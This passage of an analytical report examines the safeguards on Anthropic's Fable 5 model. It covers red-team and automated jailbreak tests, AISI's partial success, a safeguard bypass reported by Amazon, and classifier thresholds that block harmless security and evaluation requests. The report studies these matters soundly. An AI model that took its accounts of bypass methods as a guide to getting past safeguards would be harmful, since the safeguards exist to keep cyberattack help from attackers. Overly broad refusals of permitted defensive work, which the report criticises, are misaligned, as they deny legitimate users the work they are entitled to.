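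| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |

In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for each weakness they find, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The system card shows that those hours came from the public competition, where people attacked Opus 4.8 protected by a similar set of safeguards. Far fewer attempts targeted Fable 5 itself. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks on a large scale or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked.

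Anthropic's automated attacker, which could go back and try again, completed 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with that model's normal safeguards and 73% on Opus 4.7. This is good evidence of a large improvement, although Anthropic designed and ran the test itself. Anthropic had chosen tasks that older models could usually do, so the safeguards, rather than a lack of skill, probably caused the failures.

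The most worrying result came from AISI, whose testers within a few hours got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. They had not reliably completed a long attack by the release, but they were still trying. AISI warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the testers took, because they had to adapt their methods to long tasks.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect, and it planned to fix any public universal jailbreak quickly. AISI's results are consistent with that estimate for long attacks, but not for single questions.

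A test that finds no jailbreak shows only that the safeguards withstood the effort the testers made. Criminals can spend longer and share what they learn. There was also little reason to expect Fable 5's safeguards to be the first that could not be bypassed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government summarised in December 2025, found that safeguards were improving but that every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way.

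Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a company that runs a model on its own computers can change the safeguards after someone defeats them, or suspend the model. Safeguards that resist attack for only a few days are therefore still useful if the company notices the attack, but an attacker who keeps a method secret may be able to use it for much longer.

### The release was narrower than many people had feared

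On 28 May Bloomberg Government described models with "cybersecurity capabilities comparable to Mythos", and Kachwala reported that Anthropic would release its Mythos models to all customers. Readers of only those accounts could reasonably expect every customer to get the models' hacking ability. Help Net Security's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.8, prepares Mythos-class models for all customers* said the release would come only once more safeguards were in place, but nobody outside Anthropic could say what those safeguards would block.

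Twelve days later Reuters described the product, Fable 5, as a public version of Mythos with guardrails barring its use in areas such as cybersecurity. Ali had worried about small businesses facing attackers who had the model, and Herder had the same worry about hospitals. Both concerns make sense for Mythos without guardrails, but they apply to Fable 5 only if attackers can get past its safeguards or if Opus 4.8's help is already dangerous. In the second case, the harm began before 9 June.

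Hörndlein had expected wide access to expose old flaws in neglected open-source software, but most of that benefit depended on abilities that Anthropic withheld. Programmers such as Moosmann, however, got nearly everything they wanted.

### What had changed since 22 May

Anthropic declared its safeguards ready 18 days after writing that no company had strong enough safeguards, and a week after repeating that they did not yet exist. Penn said the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident" in the guardrails (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic had been improving them for several months. It said it had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams.

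Anthropic also made its "safety margin", the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose, much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This second change needed no technical breakthrough. A classifier gives each request something like a suspicion score, and the company chooses the score at which it blocks a request. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless work.

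On 2 June Anthropic described making safeguards both strong and precise as a major challenge. A week later it released safeguards that it considered strong but admitted were imprecise. It wrote in the system card that it had put robustness and coverage first "in order to launch Fable more quickly". The safeguards probably improved in those weeks, but Anthropic also lowered its standard for precision, so customers had more harmless requests blocked.

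Some observers thought the decision had more to do with business. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* argued that Anthropic "was always going to ship Mythos", because a company about to sell shares would not withhold its most capable model indefinitely. Stratechery expressed some sympathy for cynics who noticed that a model described as "too dangerous" for the public was released two months later.

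Anthropic had always meant to release models of this class, so Forrester's argument explains why it released them better than it explains why the safeguards were ready in June. The more serious objection is that Anthropic set the standard, judged whether it had met it, and released the models before AISI had finished testing. Anthropic did at least publish AISI's partial success and the limits of its own bounty, so readers could check its judgment against some evidence. In May, the Croatian magazine Bug had complained that there was no independent check.

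Others doubted that any safeguard would last. Semafor called whether the safeguards could withstand determined attackers the "big question" about the release. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, not to be reassured, because safeguards on language models had repeatedly failed even against lazy attempts. But in Anthropic's tests, an outside partner that the company did not name tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, which complied with none of the harmful single requests. Lazy attempts therefore seem to have failed, at least in June, though some skilled attempts succeeded.

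Albergotti argued that if Mythos was really so risky, Fable 5 potentially was too, because every earlier model had been jailbroken. Alternatively, he said, Anthropic might have been wrong about the danger. Anthropic took a third view, that safeguards can make a dangerous model much harder to misuse without stopping everyone who tries. The tests mostly support this view.

### The bypass reported within days of the launch

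Within three days of the launch, Amazon told the US government that its researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, which led to the directive of 12 June. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was.

Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the findings minor. After reviewing Amazon's report for two weeks, it wrote that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results. In its view, the bypass reached only the safety margin, where Anthropic blocks work that is unlikely to be dangerous. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

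Officials called it a national security threat. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and should have fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

Anthropic judged the bypass by how much it helped an attacker. Officials seem to have been more concerned about the model behind the safeguards, since one had said that rivals' models posed no such threat because they were less capable. Anthropic has the better evidence on the reported bypass, because an attacker gains almost nothing if a model already on sale gives the same answer. But officials reasonably worried about what might follow. A minor bypass can help people find a more serious one, and AISI had already made progress towards such a jailbreak.

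No universal jailbreak had appeared by 30 June, when the government lifted its controls. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It wrote that CAISI researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI's opinion is more independent than Anthropic's, but this account of it comes from Anthropic.

Part of the dispute arose because there was no agreed way to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic began drafting a rating system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much it adds to what other tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could learn of it. The June bypass would score very low on the first criterion, but a government that cares most about the worst possible outcome might weigh the criteria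 differently.

### The cost to legitimate security workers

A classifier often can't distinguish a defender from an attacker by the request alone, so Anthropic blocked such requests from both. It recommended that defenders use Opus 4.8 through its Cyber Verification Program instead.

Many security workers thought the blocks went much too far. Matt Suiche, an industry veteran, complained in TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that asking for secure code was enough to get a user downgraded to a weaker model. Every programmer should write secure code, and doing so is one of the easiest ways to prevent flaws. If programmers learn to leave out the word "secure" to keep the better model, the safeguard makes software slightly worse.

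Suiche thought the system reacted to keywords, but its design is more complicated. The testing firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and found that the classifiers recognised the overall pattern of an operation as well as risky words. Both could be right, because a large safety margin can make a sophisticated detector behave like a simple keyword filter on everyday requests.

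Penn had told Axios on 9 June that Anthropic expected fewer harmless requests to fall back to Opus 4.8 over time. At first, however, the classifier that Anthropic added after Amazon's report flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris welcomed the model's return but objected that the guardrails still interrupted defensive work and gave defenders weaker models. Attackers who use an open-weight model don't face these interruptions.

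The strongest objection to relying on safeguards is that, for security work, they left most defenders roughly where they had been on 28 May. Restricted access gave about 200 organisations the full ability and everyone else nothing. Fable 5 gave everyone a better model for ordinary work, but most defenders gained much less for security than the word "release" suggests. They lost nothing compared with the restricted period, since they could still use Opus 4.8.

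The blocks also made it harder to check Anthropic's claims. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days.

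### The arrangement by November 2026

Anthropic kept its public line of models with safeguards and had added Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 by November. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* page also lists an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced mistaken blocks.

Anthropic loosened its rules for security work more on Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reported that the model blocked cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5. According to the article, Anthropic allowed everyday defensive work, such as scanning source code for vulnerabilities, but still routed requests to write exploits to Opus 4.8. This boundary is more useful for defenders, and it fits the evidence from the spring, when many models could find flaws but Mythos Preview stood out at building attacks.

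Anthropic then extended similar safeguards to its cheaper Opus line as those models became more capable. It described Opus 5.5 as the first Opus model to launch with safeguards of a similar class to Fable 5.1's in cybersecurity, biology and distillation.

Anthropic still called the blocks "intentionally broad" on its help page for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Blocked biology requests could now go to the newer Opus 5, but requests about offensive hacking techniques still went to Opus 4.8, a model from May. A security worker without special access could therefore buy much better models for most tasks than in the spring, but anyone who asked either Fable model for an exploit to test a patch still got Opus 4.8.
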